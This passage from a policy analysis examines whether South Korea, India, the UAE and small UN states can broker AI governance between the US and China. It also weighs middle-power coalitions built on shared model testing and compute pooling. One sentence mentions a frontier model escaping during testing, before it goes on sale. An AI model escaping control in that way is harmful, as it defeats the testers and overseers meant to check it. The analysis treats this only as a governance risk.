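South Korea has often hosted international meetings, but China has agreed to less there than it did at Bletchley Park. China did not sign either of the main texts from the 2024 Seoul AI summit, or the one from that year's conference on military AI. Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, and Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) treats that meeting as the starting point for their contacts in 2026. South Korea provided the venue, but there is no public sign that it proposed anything on AI.

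South Korea has more technical capacity than most would-be brokers. According to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China. Its companies also lead in high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. South Korea could in principle offer China this memory as an inducement when mediating, but it would need US permission because US rules have restricted exports of the memory to China since December 2024.

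India's position is different because its government claims to speak for developing countries. At the New Delhi summit, it presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Resisting both powers is different from helping them agree. India also had commercial aims, and Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment boost at $200 billion.

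On the last day of the summit, India signed the Pax Silica declaration. Bhandari points out that the text mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once, and sees the declaration as part of an American effort to spread US technology and contain China's. Signing appeals to India because it runs its models largely on Nvidia and Google chips, and the Biden administration had planned to make it apply for licences to buy advanced ones. Bhandari still expects India to hedge. If it kept Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it would do so for its own reasons rather than at Washington's request, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment.

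China has little reason to accept India as a go-between. Soldiers from both countries died on their disputed border in 2020, and the two compete for influence over the same developing countries. Indian diplomats can argue for those countries' interests, but many of those countries have chosen to work on AI through WAICO, an organisation based in Shanghai. SESEC lists Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya among its members.

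### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has experience as a mediator, having helped arrange many prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine. Those exchanges were easier to verify than promises about AI, because each side could count the people who came home.

Emirati companies and institutes have trained capable open models, and the United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres, including a Stargate site in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The chips come from the United States, and Washington has already used this dependence. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

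The Emirates took part in the first meeting of Pax Silica in December 2025 and joined the group in January 2026, according to The National (2026). Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes the group as crucial to an American strategy to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China. In June the Emirates signed the wider American statement on the opportunities of AI. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* presents this as a closer partnership with Washington.

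Beijing may nevertheless find the Emirates acceptable as hosts. The two countries trade heavily, and Bhandari mentions concern in the United States that the Emirates still work with China on AI. The summit that the Emirates will host in 2028 would test this. Chinese officials could attend a large public meeting at little risk, but they would be less likely to bring sensitive test data to a country whose supply of chips depends on American approval.

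### Small states at the United Nations

Some of the clearest brokering on AI has come from countries with little AI industry. When the UN General Assembly wants a text on a difficult subject, its president often asks the ambassadors of two states to lead the negotiations. These "co-facilitators" consult the members, write a draft, and revise it in response to objections until no member blocks it.

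Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain brokered the August 2025 resolution that created the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote. One practical compromise was to hold the Dialogue alongside existing conferences in Geneva and New York, as the passage quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) shows. This limited extra travel and cost, which matters to small delegations.

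Neither Spain nor Costa Rica was neutral. Spain belongs to NATO, and in 2023 Costa Rica had adopted rules that in effect kept Chinese suppliers out of its 5G network. China accepted the two countries because the Assembly's president had appointed them and any member could object to their draft. A clear mandate and an open procedure can make up for a lack of neutrality. Costa Rica has since joined Pax Silica, so a similar appointment might be harder now.

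Two other small states chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue in July 2026. The UN lists the co-chairs as Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In it, López and Tammsaar stress unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. Such a summary lets the chairs record a discussion without asking every state to approve each sentence, but it does not commit states to anything.

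The United States did not block the 2025 resolution, but six months later it voted against the panel's members. Co-facilitators can find wording that a major power will tolerate, but they have nothing to offer or withhold if that power changes its position. They also mediate among 193 states, and the president of the General Assembly could not appoint them to a private negotiation between Bessent and He.

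### The case for acting without the two powers

Supporters of coalitions doubt that middle powers should wait for Washington and Beijing to find them useful. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, argues that both powers put their own advantage before safety, so European countries, Canada, Australia, Japan and others must build safety institutions. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026 strengthened this view.

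*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" share computing power, data and researchers to build models close to the frontier. The Paris Peace Forum (2025), which published the plan's main findings, estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the European Union 5, which leaves about 5 per cent for all other countries. If those countries pooled all their capacity with the EU's, they would have two-thirds as much as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. The plan is possible because one training project needs only part of a country's capacity, but the partners would have to divert many chips from other work.

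A smaller step would be to share the cost of running existing models. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) recommends expanding the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit that gives people access to Switzerland's Apertus and other open models over the web. This would help countries keep a basic service if a foreign supplier withdrew, though it would not bring them to the frontier.

Governments can divide the work of testing models and compare results, as their institutes already do on a small scale. They can test open models without permission. They could ask developers of closed models to accept a single joint test instead of a separate one in each country, which would save the companies time.

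The main obstacle to common rules among middle powers is that few of them have binding rules to combine. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited conduct and incident reports. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models could act on what they found. The paper argues that governments can close many of these gaps at home without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to ban.

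A coalition could refuse to let companies sell models that had not passed its tests. Suppose a developer releases one model everywhere on the same day, and three months of extra testing would cost it 6 per cent of its worldwide revenue. A coalition that provides 20 per cent of that revenue could impose the tests, but a country that provides 3 per cent could not, because the developer would lose less by leaving. If the developer can delay the release only in the coalition's market, the delay costs it 1.2 per cent of its worldwide revenue (6 per cent of 20 per cent). It would probably comply there and release the model everywhere else without the extra testing.

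The strength of such conditions therefore depends on whether developers can treat each market separately. Schwab and colleagues report that scholars disagree on this point. Some think developers can, because the model stays the same and only its accompanying documents change from country to country. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so companies that have signed the code will tend to follow it worldwide. The second view is more plausible for safeguards built in during training than for the timing of a release.

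Brookings also proposes using government purchasing. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year, 13.6 per cent of the EU's GDP, and could reserve part of this for AI systems that meet shared standards. Countries that contributed money, data or orders would get access to the common computers and models. The plan concentrates on factories, hospitals and power grids, where buyers care about who controls a system. It would do little about a frontier model that escapes during testing, before it goes on sale.

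### Objections and replies

Any such coalition would depend on the American technology it wanted to rely on less. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings recommends as a starting point, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Washington could delay the licences for them. The draft American letter objects to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, and Brookings warns that this wording could cover a coalition of middle powers that had nothing to do with Beijing.

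Brookings replies that the dependence is mutual, since American companies need European lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory. It opposes using these supplies as threats, because that could provoke the confrontation governments hope to avoid. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj is more willing to bargain with them and cites a proposal to pool such assets in exchange for access to American frontier models. The obvious American response would be to offer each ally a separate deal. As guywj notes, such deals could also break up a plan for a joint frontier model, so switching to that plan would not remove the problem.

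The members' interests also diverge. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and European governments compete to host the same data centres. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, which then developed its own supplies. Liu (2026) uses this example in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* to argue against self-reliance and for small groups in which each member supplies something different. Small groups are easier to hold together, but a group small enough to agree may be too small a market to influence developers.

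It is unclear how much leverage a state such as Canada has over frontier developers. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an unnamed policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant reported that many employees of American AI companies wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust their own government to act in good faith. This evidence is second-hand, and employees do not decide when to release a model. In the same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, which would suit Canada's security interests but disappoint those who wanted him to lead an independent one.

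In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers should compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. In an interview with Reed, Leicht called a joint frontier project promising but unlikely to happen. Their advice is realistic about industrial strength, but it offers less protection against accidents, because a country that uses frontier models everywhere has more to lose if one fails.

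Shared testing holds up best against these objections. It needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model, it can begin with two or three countries, and its results are useful even if no developer is forced to respond. It could also help its members join talks between the powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council and add other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. A coalition with good testers would have a stronger case for a seat than any member alone.

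### The states compared

| State | Main role so far | Ties to the United States | Ties to China | Technical capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Convenor and author in 2023; now also a coalition builder | Close ally; in Pax Silica | Official AI dialogue since 2025 | Tests frontier models before release | China signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| South Korea | Hedger and host | Ally; in Pax Silica | Main market for its chips | Memory chips; eight notable models in 2025 | Temporary waivers for its chipmakers; China signed neither main Seoul summit text |
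| India | Voice for developing countries; hedger | In Pax Silica; relies on US chips | Rival with a disputed border | Many engineers; limited computing power | Both powers signed the New Delhi Declaration |
| United Arab Emirates | Future summit host | In Pax Silica; relies on US chips | Large trade; some work on AI | Open models and very large data centres | Will host the 2028 summit |
| Singapore | Convenor of scientists | Defence partner; in Pax Silica | Largest trading partner | Safety institute that tests in many languages | Two research agendas with contributors from both powers |
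| Switzerland | Venue | Represents US interests in Iran; relies on US chips | Has hosted Chinese officials for AI and trade talks | Strong universities; an open research model | Hosted the 2024 AI talks; will host the 2027 summit |
| Costa Rica and Spain | Authors of a UN text | Costa Rica in Pax Silica; Spain in NATO | Normal relations, with limits on Chinese 5G suppliers in Costa Rica | Not needed for the task | The 2025 resolution, adopted without a vote |
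| El Salvador and Estonia | Chairs of a UN meeting | Friendly; Estonia in NATO | Diplomatic relations | Not needed for the task | A summary that binds nobody |
| Kazakhstan | Hedger | In Pax Silica | In WAICO | Important mainly for its minerals | Membership of both groups, now under US pressure |
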